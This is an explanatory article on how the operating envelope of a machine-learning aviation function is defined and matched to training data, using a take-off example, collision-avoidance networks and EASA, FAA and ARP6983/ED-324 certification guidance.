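# Matching Training Data to Functional Intent When Setting the Operating Envelope of a Learned Aviation Function

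## Learned aviation functions and what their operating envelope is

A learned aviation function is a task that a machine-learning model performs on an aircraft or in the ground systems that serve it. Engineers gather examples, each pairing an input with the correct output, and a training algorithm fits a mathematical function (usually a neural network) to them, so the engineers do not write the behaviour out as rules. The operating envelope is the set of conditions in which the function has to work, such as speeds, altitudes, weather, light and the state of the sensors that feed it. For conventional avionics, engineers set the envelope in written requirements before design begins. A learned function also has a second envelope, the range of conditions its examples contain, and nothing in the training process makes the two agree.

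*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an invented take-off function whose specified envelope runs from standstill to Mach 0.4 (four tenths of the speed of sound) and from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy aircraft, including cargo aircraft, often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so the function might encounter speeds up to Mach 0.5 in service. The designers also find too few recorded take-offs below sea level to train on, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero and above. The function now has three different envelopes, because actual operation covers a wider speed range than the specification and the model covers a narrower altitude range. Whether the missing speeds are an error depends on whether the manufacturer intended the function for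 cargo aircraft, which no dataset records. If the engineers collected their data to the specification, testing the model on held-back take-offs would not reveal the problem, because those records also stop at Mach 0.4.

### How requirements reach a piece of software

Aircraft development starts from what the whole aircraft must do and works downwards. Engineers divide each aircraft function among systems, divide the systems into subsystems, and finally allocate requirements to items, which are bounded sets of hardware or software analysed as one unit. For example, if the aircraft must hold its approach path to a runway within a set tolerance in stated weather, the navigation system must report sideways deviation from that path at a certain accuracy and rate, and a program inside that system must compute the deviation from radio signals. Engineers link each requirement to the one above it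 and each piece of code to a requirement. When a design choice creates a requirement with no parent, called a derived requirement, they examine its effect on safety separately.

An inspector can follow these links down from the top to confirm that the software implements every need, and up from the bottom to find code that no requirement explains and that might do something nobody wanted. Much of regulators' confidence in avionics software depends on inspectors being able to trace the links in both directions.

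The amount of evidence a developer must produce depends on the function's development assurance level, a grade from A to E that reflects the worst effect a fault could have. Level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones, D for minor ones, and E for failures with no effect on safety. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a level D function in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Recommended Cruise Level, a compact neural network from the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, suggests a good cruising altitude to the pilot. It is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

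### Where the chain breaks

In supervised learning, the training algorithm compares the model's output on each example with the correct output and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average error. In a neural network, the parameters are numerical weights on the connections between nodes and biases on the nodes. Engineers train on one part of the data, tune on a second part (the validation data) and measure performance on a third (the test data), which they must never use for training or tuning. They then freeze the model so that its parameters don't change in service.

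Those parameters are the function's low-level design, and no individual parameter can be traced to a requirement. In conventional software, a reviewer can point to the line that compares altitude with 500 feet and to the requirement that calls for the comparison, but a network has no such line. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a guideline for machine learning in aviation. Their presentation on it, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), identifies this as the gap in current certification: a machine develops the low-level design, and nobody can trace it directly to the functional need.

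Structural coverage, a usual test of conventional software, also fails for neural networks. It measures the share of a program's statements and branches that tests have exercised, and a low figure exposes code that the requirements did not lead testers to. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test case can score 100 per cent, which makes the figure uninformative. Earlier, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed the existing standards for software, hardware and systems against a typical machine-learning development. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it concluded that traditional methods cannot give adequate confidence on their own.

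Requirements still descend in the ordinary way to the unit that contains the model, and engineers can still check that the software running on the aircraft reproduces the model they trained. They lose only the step in between, from the requirements on that unit to the model's parameters. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report meant to inform the US regulator, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) add that the loss affects "certain kinds of functionality, e.g., perception", so it need not be equally serious for every function. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) says that learned behaviour may be hard to specify fully by passing requirements down.

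Agogino and colleagues treat training data as instances of the requirements on the trained model's behaviour. For example, an image of an approach with the runway outlined amounts to a very small requirement that the model produce that outline when given that image. A dataset is then a specification that consists only of particular cases and leaves the training algorithm to infer the general rule that connects them. Engineers already know what makes a set of requirements good, so they can judge a dataset by the same criteria.

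They also need some way to judge the model between the cases. Agogino and colleagues call a model generalisable if it performs as required on inputs from its envelope that it did not meet in development. The quantity of interest is the generalisation gap, the difference between the model's performance on the true distribution of inputs in use and its performance on the training data:

$$\text{gap} = \left|\,\text{error in use} - \text{error on the training data}\,\right|$$

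Engineers don't know the first term before the aircraft flies, so they use the error on the test data instead. This is sound if the test data come from the same distribution as real operation. In the take-off case they do not, so the measured gap could be close to zero even though the model had no basis for its outputs at Mach 0.45.

EASA calls the work that has to replace the missing links "learning assurance". It covers the planned activities that justify confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process, and that the result meets its requirements, generalises, and stays stable when inputs vary.

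### The names of the envelope

Functional intent is what a function is meant to do and in which conditions. A function's requirements should express this intent, but they may not. If the manufacturer of the take-off function meant to sell it for cargo aircraft, the functional intent included Mach 0.5 from the start and the written requirement was wrong.

The operational domain (OD) specifies all foreseeable operating conditions for the whole aircraft or system. It includes the aircraft's flight envelope, which is the permitted combinations of altitude and speed. When engineers allocate requirements to lower layers, they also allocate the OD, and the portion a component receives is its operational design domain (ODD). Car makers first developed the ODD concept for automated driving, where they usually build it from driving scenarios. Kaakai and colleagues instead build theirs from parameters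 and data.

The ML model is the trained mathematical function alone. It usually needs processing before it to clean and scale its inputs, and after it to turn its outputs into usable quantities. The ML constituent is one or more models together with this processing, and engineers treat it as a single unit for assurance. The NASA report uses "machine learnt component" for much the same thing. Conventional system development hands over to machine learning at the ML constituent, and both the constituent and the model have an ODD.

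Engineers describe each of these domains by listing parameters, giving each a range of permitted values and, where it matters, stating how often the values occur. Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters describe conditions outside the aircraft, such as temperature, wind, ice, or the brightness and contrast that reach a camera. Operational parameters, such as altitude and pitch angle, describe the aircraft's state. System health parameters specify whether the function must keep working with a failed sensor or a damaged control surface. Together, the ranges define a box with one dimension per parameter. The real envelope often fills only part of this box because some combinations of values are impossible. For example, an aircraft cannot fly at its highest altitude and its lowest speed at once.

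The model's ODD may match the constituent's, or be smaller where the designers lack data, as with take-offs below sea level. It may also be larger than the system's OD if they want a margin. When it is smaller, the rest of the constituent has to handle the inputs that the model's ODD excludes. In Kaakai and colleagues' example, a take-off at 500 feet below sea level is within the constituent's ODD but outside the model's, so the constituent has to catch that input before the model produces an output. Kaakai and colleagues also name the ways data can fall on the wrong side of a boundary (outliers, novelties and inliers). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner and Christensen, 2026) places the OD, the constituent's ODD and a description of the intended operation at the centre of EASA's approach.

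### What makes a dataset fit the envelope

If data are instances of requirements, the qualities of good requirements should have counterparts in data. Agogino and colleagues define several, and a function that finds the runway in a camera image can illustrate them.

Data are relevant when their characteristics relate to both the functional intent and the intended operating conditions. Photographs of real runways taken from a terminal roof are not relevant to a function used for landing, even if an engineer labels them perfectly, because no landing aircraft has that view.

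A representative dataset reflects the characteristics of the intended conditions and how common each condition is. For example, if a fifth of the planned landings take place at night, about a fifth of the landings in the dataset do too.

A dataset is complete when it sufficiently covers every valid combination of parameters in the envelope. A dataset that contains night landings and wet landings but no wet landings at night is incomplete, even if it covers every value of both parameters. Agogino and colleagues call this internal completeness because it assumes that someone has already identified all the characteristics that matter. A dataset can therefore be complete in this sense even if the list of characteristics omits low sun. Completeness can also refer to verification. Stefani (2026) reports that EASA's guidance requires applicants to demonstrate completeness of the ODD, meaning that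 they have verified the system across all the relevant conditions within it.

The NASA report treats data that represent a population as also complete. That holds for an ideal sample, but with a finite one, making the data more complete can make them less representative. Suppose one landing in ten thousand combines low sun with a wet runway. A random sample of 5,000 landings is representative, but has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no such landing. To be sure of including some, the engineers must seek them out or simulate them, which makes these landings more common in the data than in operation.

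Accuracy is how close the recorded values are to the true ones. This applies to labels too, so a region marked as runway must contain a runway. Agogino and colleagues also include fidelity to the functional intent, meaning that the data should not encode unwanted behaviour, as can happen when all of it comes from a single source.

Balance applies to functions that sort inputs into classes, and it calls for roughly equal numbers of examples of each class. For example, if a model has to report whether a runway is clear or occupied, and one image in a thousand shows an occupied runway, a model that always answers "clear" is right 99.9 per cent of the time but useless, because it never detects an occupied runway. Training on equal numbers of both kinds of image guards against this, but the resulting dataset is biased by definition because its proportions differ from those in the real world. Agogino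 and colleagues accept that bias as desirable. Training data may therefore need to depart deliberately from the true proportions, but an estimate of the error in service needs to reflect them.

Data are valid if they are relevant and representative, and therefore also accurate and complete. This definition deliberately parallels system development, where validating requirements means determining that they are correct and complete.

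### Intent as a rule and intent as examples

The missing links do more harm when the functional intent exists only in the data. For some functions, it also exists elsewhere. Recommended Cruise Level, for example, replaced a computationally intensive algorithm, so its engineers could use that algorithm to work out the right answer for any input.

The best-known case in research is airborne collision avoidance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the ACAS X family of systems as the successor to TCAS II, the equipment in today's airliners that warns pilots of nearby traffic and tells them to climb or descend. The designers of ACAS X describe an encounter between two aircraft by a few quantities, such as their distance apart, relative direction and speeds, and lay a grid over the possible values. For each grid point, they compute in advance the expected penalty for each possible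 advisory, with a large penalty for a collision and a small one for a needless alert. In flight, the system looks up the current situation in this table and selects the advisory with the lowest expected penalty. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, has five horizontal advisories: no manoeuvre, or a weak or strong turn to either side. An early table for it took up about two gigabytes, a lot for avionics hardware, so researchers trained small neural networks to approximate the table's penalties in a few megabytes. The networks are a research substitute, and the standardised systems use the tables.

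With such a network, engineers can generate as many correct examples as they like and take the intended envelope from the table's limits. They can also compare the network with the table at every grid point and treat any difference as an error in the network. They still have to check whether the table itself is right and how the network behaves between grid points.

EASA lists visual landing guidance by computer vision among its use cases for airworthiness and air operations. A requirement for this function can state how accurately it must locate the runway, from what distance and in what visibility, but no formula defines a runway in terms of an image's pixels. People recognise runways by sight and pass that knowledge on by labelling images. For images that nobody has labelled, there is no reference answer to look up. The conditions that affect a camera, such as glare, worn paint, snow along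 the edges or a parallel taxiway, are also much harder to enumerate than the few quantities that describe an encounter between two aircraft. Agogino and colleagues also use perception as their example when they describe the loss of traceability.

### The rules in late 2026

EASA and the FAA both expect applicants to define an envelope and show that their data fit it, but neither has finished general rules for how to do so. EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers systems that assist people (Level 1 in EASA's scheme) or team up with them (Level 2), and models trained by supervised or unsupervised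 learning. The framework is generic, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply it to the regulations for each domain of aviation.

AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026 and that, as of September, EASA had not published its responses. EASA had not yet released the second proposal. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of its non-binding concept paper on AI and took comments on it until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems (those that may run with no person present).

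The industry guideline is a single text with two numbers, ARP6983 for SAE International in the United States and ED-324 for EUROCAE in Europe. The scope of its first issue is deliberately small. The August 2025 draft covered both airborne and air traffic systems, but only models that learn from labelled examples and do not adapt in service, and only up to assurance level C. Developers must carry out the usual hazard assessment first, and they cannot use the guideline if the result is level A or B. Recommended Cruise Level is well within this scope, but a vision function that steered an airliner to touchdown with nothing to cross-check it would very probably fall outside it. EASA has also set level C as the limit for the applications it will accept at first.

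Publication of ED-324 has been delayed. When SAE International and EUROCAE presented the draft, they were working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot, planned a second ballot for March 2026 and aimed to publish in June. EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still lists ED-324 as a draft and now gives a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material on use cases and reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA had worried about such a delay because it wanted the guideline in time to support its own rulemaking.

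The FAA, by contrast, is approving individual applications first and leaving general rules for later. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on a means of compliance for Recommended Cruise Level, in which the company documented the network's ODD, how it had collected and curated the data, and the test results. The FAA also thinks ARP6983/ED-324 puts too much weight on the development process and too little on evaluating the model installed on the aircraft. It expects applicants to demonstrate characteristics of the model itself, including data completeness, by which it means that the modelling data cover the domain of valid inputs.

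## How training data and functional intent come apart

The take-off function from Kaakai and colleagues uses only two parameters, Mach number and altitude, to illustrate most of the ways data can fail to fit the envelope when applicants must show that they do. The example is schematic, and its Mach 0.5 value is illustrative, not measured. Its names for the different kinds of data matter more than its numbers, because Kaakai and colleagues expect them to serve as reference terms in ARP6983/ED-324. That document is still a draft, so the definitions may change.

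### The nested envelopes

Imagine a chart with Mach number along the bottom and altitude up the side. The largest region on it is the aircraft's flight envelope, which covers every phase of flight and is the operational domain in this example. The take-off subsystem receives the bottom part of it. Inside that part lie three smaller regions, where $M$ is the Mach number and $h$ the altitude in feet:

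$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Model:} \quad & 0 \le M \le 0.4, \quad 0 \le h \le 15{,}000 \\
\text{Constituent as specified:} \quad & 0 \le M \le 0.4, \quad -1{,}300 \le h \le 15{,}000 \\
\text{Constituent as operated:} \quad & 0 \le M \le 0.5, \quad -1{,}300 \le h \le 15{,}000
\end{aligned}
$$

Each region contains the one listed above it. A shortage of data determined the model's lower limit, and cargo aircraft account for the extra speed in service. Nobody writes down the as-operated region beforehand, so the engineers learn its shape from flights.

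Mach 0.4 at sea level is about 265 knots, faster than any airliner's lift-off speed. "Take-off" in the example must therefore include the first part of the climb, which also explains why it can extend to 15,000 feet.

If the three regions were plain rectangles, the model's would cover 92 per cent of the specified area and 74 per cent of the as-operated area. These shares are a poor measure of risk, because aircraft do not spend equal time in every part of the chart. The missing strip at the bottom does not affect an airline that uses no airport below sea level, whereas a cargo airline might exceed Mach 0.4 on most of its departures. Mach 0.5 is also inside the aircraft's flight envelope, so the crew would have no reason to treat it as abnormal, and any mistake would be in what the engineers allocated to the take-off function.

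### Edges and corners

Kaakai and colleagues call a data point nominal if it lies in the interior of an envelope and is correct with respect to the requirements. An edge case lies on the boundary, with exactly one parameter at its limit. They define a corner case as having "at least one" parameter at its limit, but in their worked example it needs two or more. Only the second version is consistent with their treating the categories as disjoint, because under the first, every edge case would also be a corner case.

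The model has to meet its requirements on edge and corner cases as well as in the interior of the operating envelope. This can be harder near a boundary because the training examples there all lie on one side of it. Agogino and colleagues note that extreme values are not necessarily rare. For example, every take-off begins at standstill, the lowest possible Mach number.

The same take-off condition can be nominal in one envelope, an edge case in another and an outlier (a point outside the envelope) in a third:

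| Condition | Model | Constituent as specified | Constituent as operated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.1 at 0 ft | Edge case | Nominal | Nominal |
| Mach 0.4 at 0 ft | Corner case | Edge case | Nominal |
| Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Corner case | Edge case |
| Mach 0.5 at −1,300 ft | Outlier | Outlier | Corner case |

The word "outlier" therefore means little until one names the envelope.

Some corners of the chart represent states an aircraft cannot reach. Taken separately, the specified ranges allow an aircraft to be stationary at 15,000 feet, but no airport has a runway that high. Kaakai and colleagues call this an infeasible corner case and class it as an outlier. An aircraft can pass through 15,000 feet while climbing, so neither range is wrong on its own. The engineers have to exclude the combination, which turns the rectangle into an irregular pentagon. The second issue of EASA's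 *Concept Paper* allows this by letting the range of one operating parameter depend on the value of another.

If the engineers leave the corner in, they may search for recordings that cannot exist, or simulate them and train the model on an impossible situation. Measured coverage of the rectangle would also stay below 100 per cent. The danger in flight is small, because no healthy aircraft will produce that input. A failed airspeed sensor could, but the impossible combination would then help reveal the fault.

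### A requirement nobody wrote

Cargo take-offs between Mach 0.4 and Mach 0.5 are more serious. If the manufacturer intended the function for cargo aircraft, a requirement is missing, and the model could meet every written requirement and still be unfit for its intended use.

Three criteria from the FAA help identify what has gone wrong. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) says they came from an FAA initiative, begun in 2016, to find the smallest set of properties that would justify certifying a product. Intent means that the defined functions are correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour. Correctness means that the implementation does what the definition requires under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the implementation beyond the definition has no unacceptable effect on safety. The white paper considers the three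 too abstract to use for certification without refinement, but they are specific enough to classify the missing Mach range as a failure of intent.

The example also suggests that such an omission can arise when a chart leaves out a relevant parameter. Kaakai and colleagues mention that a system's operational domain is closely related to a functional one, which may include take-off weights, city pairs, routes and airports. The chart has two axes, and neither is weight, so a cargo take-off at Mach 0.45 is an outlier. With a weight axis, the engineers could have set a higher Mach limit for heavier aircraft, and the same take-off would have been nominal.

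Kaakai and colleagues give three reasons why data that belong inside an envelope can end up outside it: an error in the requirements, a deficiency in data collection, or a lack of knowledge. All three would produce the same kind of entry in a log of inputs that the constituent rejected, such as a take-off at Mach 0.45, so an engineer would have to go back to the intended use to find out which was the cause.

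### Data nobody collected

The function is correctly required to work below sea level, but the training data has no recordings from there. Restricting the model's inputs works only if the rest of the constituent keeps the excluded inputs from reaching it. Agogino and colleagues list failure to exclude them as one of three sources of inputs unlike anything in the training data, along with incomplete envelopes and poor data acquisition. When this failure occurs, the requirements, envelopes and data can all be correct, and the fault is in the design of the constituent.

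Collision avoidance provides a real example of training data that are much narrower than the eventual use. HCAS is an open-source research version of a horizontal collision-avoidance system, inspired by early prototypes of ACAS Xu. Its advisory table assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, or about 118 knots. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) compressed this table into a neural network and stored the correct answer for every grid point the network got wrong. In flight, the system would check the stored answers first and use the network only if it found none. The combination agrees with the original table at every grid point, while the network alone agrees at only about 97 per cent of them.

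However, agreement with the table can be measured only at the speeds the table covers. It has no entry for an intruder at 400 feet per second, so the network's output at that speed cannot be checked against it. Christensen and colleagues put the state spaces of the full ACAS X specifications at up to four orders of magnitude larger than the tables they compressed. They present HCAS as a proof of concept, and the restricted range of speeds is deliberate. In a product, the same restriction would be a mismatch between data and functional intent, and the comparison would not reveal it, because agreement with the table would still be 100 per cent.

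Training data can also cover every part of the envelope but in the wrong proportions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) distinguishes this lack of representativeness from a lack of completeness.

Suppose the take-off model is wrong on 1 per cent of departures from low airports and 10 per cent of departures from high ones. If high airports supply 2 per cent of the test data, the measured error is about 1.2 per cent. An airline that flies 30 per cent of its departures from high airports would see an error of 3.7 per cent. This happens even with the same model and every input inside its envelope, because the test data gave too little weight to the difficult departures from high airports.

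### A parameter nobody listed

Novelty data appear to be inside the envelope only because its description omits a relevant parameter. In an example from Kaakai and colleagues, the missing parameter is air temperature. An aircraft is at 14,000 feet and Mach 0.3, but the model responds as if it were at Mach 0.225. They attribute the difference to warmer air, in which the same speed gives a lower Mach number.

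The direction is right but the size is not. Mach number is true airspeed $v$ divided by the speed of sound, which depends on the absolute temperature $T$:

$$M = \frac{v}{\sqrt{\gamma R T}}$$

Here $\gamma$ and $R$ are constants for air, so at a fixed airspeed the Mach number varies inversely with the square root of the temperature. The standard temperature at 14,000 feet is about 260.4 K, or −13 °C. To bring Mach 0.3 down to 0.225 by heat alone, the air would have to be at

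$$T = 260.4 \times \left(\frac{0.3}{0.225}\right)^2 \approx 463\ \text{K},$$

which is 190 °C. The figures in the example are best taken as schematic. A warm day at a high airport might be 35 K above standard, or 22 °C. The same airspeed would then give

$$M = 0.30 \times \sqrt{\frac{260.4}{295.4}} \approx 0.28.$$

The realistic shift is much smaller, but it can still matter. Suppose the function learned from take-offs in standard air to estimate how much runway the aircraft needs to stop. At a given Mach number, the square of the airspeed is proportional to the temperature, and so is the stopping distance if the brakes slow the aircraft at the same rate. In air 35 K warmer, the aircraft would need about 13 per cent more runway than the function estimated.

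Mach 0.28 and Mach 0.30 are both well inside the envelope and probably common in the training data, so a check on the two listed parameters would find nothing wrong. According to Kaakai and colleagues, the omission occurs when designers either ignore the parameter or tacitly assume that the aircraft will operate in the environment where they collected their data. The second mistake is easy to make. If every recording comes from a cool country, temperature hardly varies in the dataset, and no analysis of that dataset would show that temperature belongs in the envelope. The engineers would have to know that from physics or from experience elsewhere.

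### A value that changed in processing

Errors can also enter the data after collection. In the take-off example, a scaling error changes the altitude of a point at Mach 0.35 from 20,000 feet to 2,000 feet. The original point was outside the take-off envelope and the engineers should have discarded it, but after the error it looks like an ordinary take-off. Kaakai and colleagues call such a point an inlier.

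If this happens in the training data, the model is trained on a record that pairs an altitude of 2,000 feet with a control setting that was right for 20,000 feet. At a given Mach number, the aerodynamic force on a control surface is proportional to air pressure, and standard pressure at 2,000 feet is about twice that at 20,000 feet. A deflection suited to the higher altitude would therefore have roughly double the intended effect at the lower one. One such record among many would probably do little harm, but a scaling error in a conversion routine would affect every record that passed through it. The same error in the aircraft's own processing would have the opposite result, because the model would give an aircraft at 20,000 feet the answer for 2,000 feet.

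A processing error can change one value inside the envelope into another that is also inside it. If someone records an altitude of 3,000 metres as 3,000 feet, the true altitude is about 9,800 feet, and both values are permissible. A range check catches a processing error only when the error pushes a value past a limit. This is why Kaakai and colleagues describe inliers as hard to distinguish from nominal data and hard to correct.

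### Behaviour nobody intended

A dataset can fit the envelope and still conflict with functional intent, because its labels may include habits that nobody wants the function to learn. The mismatches described so far concern only the conditions in which the function works. The risk of learning unwanted habits is greatest when the data come from a single source.

Suppose a model that recommends thrust settings is trained only on take-offs from one airline, whose pilots reduce thrust at 1,500 feet to limit noise over a nearby town. Because altitude is one of its inputs, the model could learn to reduce thrust at 1,500 feet everywhere. At an airport with high ground beyond the runway, the aircraft would then climb less steeply than it should. The recordings are accurate and may cover every speed and altitude in the right proportions. A test on held-back take-offs from the same airline would score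 the thrust reduction as correct.

Adding a parameter such as the airport to the envelope's description would not solve this on its own, because the engineers would still have examples of only one airline's practice. They would need take-offs from other operators, or a written requirement on thrust to judge the examples against.

Innocuity, the third of the FAA's properties, is difficult to show here because a network does not store the habit in a separate part that a reviewer could examine like a stray piece of code. The survey *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (2021) accepts that developers cannot guarantee the absence of unintended behaviour in operation, and mentions bias, mislabelled data and an inadequate learning process in that context.

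Simulated data carry a similar risk. Agogino and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm can exploit errors in a simulator, so that the model does well in simulated tests and worse in use. If the designers filled the gap below sea level with simulated take-offs, the dataset would reach the bottom of the envelope. But if the simulator handled dense air slightly wrongly, the added data would contain its errors, and a test on more simulated take-offs would not reveal them.

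### How NASA's 2024 report changed the categories

Agogino and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the 2023 paper, adopt the data categories with three changes. First, they broaden the definition of novelty. In 2023, it meant data that appear to be inside the envelope but belong outside. The 2024 report also applies it to data that appear to be outside but belong inside, so a cargo take-off at Mach 0.45 becomes novelty data if the function was meant for cargo aircraft. Kaakai and colleagues had described this reverse case but classified such data as outliers.

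Second, the report makes inliers a special case of novelty, caused by errors in data management. Third, it adds singularities, which are points inside the envelope where the model's behaviour may not be robust, or does not have to be. Decision boundaries are probably the main case, since the report exempts them from its requirement that small changes in input should leave a classification unchanged. For example, if two aircraft meet exactly head-on, turning left or right may be equally good, and a tiny change in bearing can properly switch the advice.

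The report describes the revised categories as complete by construction, meaning that they cover the model's full input space. Kaakai and colleagues had left the question of completeness to future work. The claim is reasonable, because any point is either inside or outside a given set of ranges and so always falls into some category. But it does not show that the engineers chose the right parameters. If they do not know that temperature matters, for example, they will put a take-off in warm air in the wrong category.

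The narrower definitions of 2023 are more useful to engineers who have to decide what to fix than the two-way definition, which merges inliers into novelty. Engineers can fix a scaling error by correcting the data, but a missing parameter requires a new description of the envelope and usually new data afterwards. The two-way definition is tidier because it treats every error in the envelope's description alike.

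### Where the fault lies and when it appears

Mismatches also spread from one layer to another. Agogino and colleagues describe how an inadequate definition of the operating environment at system level affects the constituent's ODD, then the data that engineers collect, and finally the model's performance. The cause of a poor result may therefore be several steps back. Conversely, if a model cannot perform well enough in some region, engineers may have to redefine the operating environment, which can alter the system's requirements, safety assessment and architecture.

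Kaakai and colleagues write that engineers discover that data are on the wrong side of a boundary during testing, while validating the envelope, or by analysing data gathered in service. They say the missing cargo requirement is found in service but do not say when the other mismatches are discovered. The other timings below are inferred from how each mismatch arises. "Novelty" and "inlier" have their 2023 meanings.

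| Mismatch | Take-off example | What is wrong | When it tends to be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement | Cargo aircraft reach Mach 0.5 | Requirement, and therefore the envelope and data that follow from it | In service |
| Missing data | Few recordings from below sea level | Data | During data collection, if the envelope includes the condition |
| Wrong proportions | Too few take-offs from high airports | Data | When engineers compare the data with planned operations, otherwise in service |
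| Missing parameter (novelty) | Warm air lowers Mach 0.30 to 0.28 | Envelope, often with the same gap in the data | During validation of the envelope, otherwise in service |
| Processing error (inlier) | 20,000 ft becomes 2,000 ft | Data | During data checks or testing, otherwise in service |
| Infeasible corner | Standstill at 15,000 ft | Envelope | During validation of the envelope or data collection |
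| Unfiltered input | A take-off from below sea level reaches the model | None of the three; the constituent's design is at fault | During integration testing, otherwise in service |
| Unintended behaviour | Thrust reduction learned from one airline | Data, sometimes with a requirement that is silent on the point | In tests on data from another source, otherwise in service |

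## The case for deriving the envelope from the intended operation

To catch the mismatches in the take-off example before the function enters service, engineers need a standard other than the training data to judge the data against. One view is that this standard should be the intended operation. Engineers first decide who will use the function, where, and in what conditions. They write the envelope from those decisions, and only then look for data.

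The main argument for this order is that a standard taken from the data can never find fault with them. Suppose the engineers instead set each limit of the envelope at the lowest or highest value in their recordings. For every parameter,

$$\frac{\text{range recorded}}{\text{range permitted}} = 1,$$

whatever the recordings contain. The take-off recordings stop at Mach 0.4, so the envelope would stop there too. If the engineers had started from a plan to sell the function to cargo airlines, the envelope would have run to Mach 0.5, and they would have seen the missing strip before anyone trained a model.

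Data also contain no information about how much a failure matters. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes ADIMA, a system that identifies which LED is connected to a shared avionics computer by measuring how the voltage changes with the current. The same measurements are used for cabin lighting and emergency lighting. If ADIMA detects no LEDs in the cabin lighting, there is no safety effect because the emergency lights still work, but detecting none in the emergency lighting is a hazardous failure. An engineer with only the voltage curves could not tell which function they were for, even though cabin lighting is level D and emergency lighting is level A.

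Deriving the envelope from the intended operation is also practical, because safety engineers, the designers of the rest of the constituent and the people who write the pilots' instructions all need to know the envelope, and they start work before most of the data exist.

### EASA's sequence from operation to data

EASA's learning assurance follows this order. The agency draws the process as a W, adding a second V for data and training to the usual V of aircraft development, which has requirements down one side and verification up the other. The objective codes below come from Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper*, published in March 2024, and the quotations follow the wording reproduced by Werner and Christensen. The codes in the draft Issue 03 may differ.

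The applicant begins with a concept of operations, which describes the system from its users' point of view. It lists the end users with their roles, responsibilities and expertise (CO-01), then the goals and main tasks of each (CO-02). If the manufacturer of the take-off function hopes to sell it to cargo airlines, the list must include cargo crews. An engineer describing those crews' tasks is likely to find out how fast they fly.

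The applicant then documents the whole concept of operations, including the division of tasks between people and the system (CO-04). EASA wants this documentation to focus on "the definition of the OD" and on operational limitations and assumptions. For take-off, this step sets the upper speed at Mach 0.5 and the lowest altitude at 1,300 feet below sea level.

The next step is a functional analysis of the system, with "functional decomposition and allocation down to the lowest level" (CO-06). It separates the functions a model will learn from those that stay conventional. In the take-off case, a model might select the control setting while ordinary code rejects altitudes the model cannot handle.

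The engineers write the ODD only after this. Under DA-03, they "define the set of parameters pertaining to the AI/ML constituent ODD" and trace each one to its counterpart in the OD, if it has one. Because of the trace, they have to explain any difference between the two. If the model's altitude range starts at zero and the OD's starts at −1,300 feet, they must say why and show what handles take-offs between those altitudes. They also describe a preliminary architecture for the constituent (DA-06). As an anticipated means of compliance with DA-07, EASA expects subject-matter experts to validate the ODD by reviewing its parameters for correctness and completeness.

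The ODD then serves as "a framework for the selection, collection, preparation of the data". Engineers use its parameters, ranges and distributions to write data quality requirements. For the take-off function, these could fix the unit and accuracy of every recorded altitude, which would guard against errors like the altitude of 3,000 metres recorded as 3,000 feet. They could also set the share of departures from high airports, so that the dataset does not have too few high airports, and specify which regions of the chart must contain recordings.

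The engineers collect and prepare data to meet these requirements, choose and describe the model's architecture (LM-01), and train the model. Verification then proceeds from the model back to the requirements. Under objectives that include DM-08 and LM-16, the applicant must show that the data are representative and that verification is complete across every operating dimension of the ODD, with no safety gaps. If the data and the ODD disagree at this stage, the data are presumed to be wrong, because the engineers fixed the ODD first and gave reasons for it.

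Werner and Christensen found EASA's text ambiguous about whether developers may base the ODD on data they have collected or must derive it entirely from requirements and functions allocated from a higher level. They chose the second reading.

### How the DLR method fills in the steps

EASA sets out what an OD and an ODD must achieve but does not prescribe a method for writing them. Werner and Christensen, with colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), propose a five-step method and apply it to pyCASX, an open-source collision-avoidance program inspired by ACAS X. The program combines HCAS with VCAS, a similar network-based system that advises climbs and descents.

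The first step produces a concept of operations with written scenarios. Some of these take the system outside its design conditions to show what the fallback is. The team describes pyCASX as a last-resort aid for pilots in European class C airspace. Both aircraft must carry ADS-B, a radio system that broadcasts an aircraft's position, speed and altitude from satellite navigation.

The second step produces the OD as a table, in a format adapted from an ISO standard for automated driving. Each row lists a condition, its range, and whether it is included or excluded. The team identified the conditions by dividing the airspace into six layers and working through the scenarios layer by layer, then refined the values using the standards that apply to ACAS X. The table includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet and airspeeds up to 600 knots, and it excludes all adverse weather. The method assumes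 that any condition missing from the table has no effect on the system, which the developers must validate afterwards.

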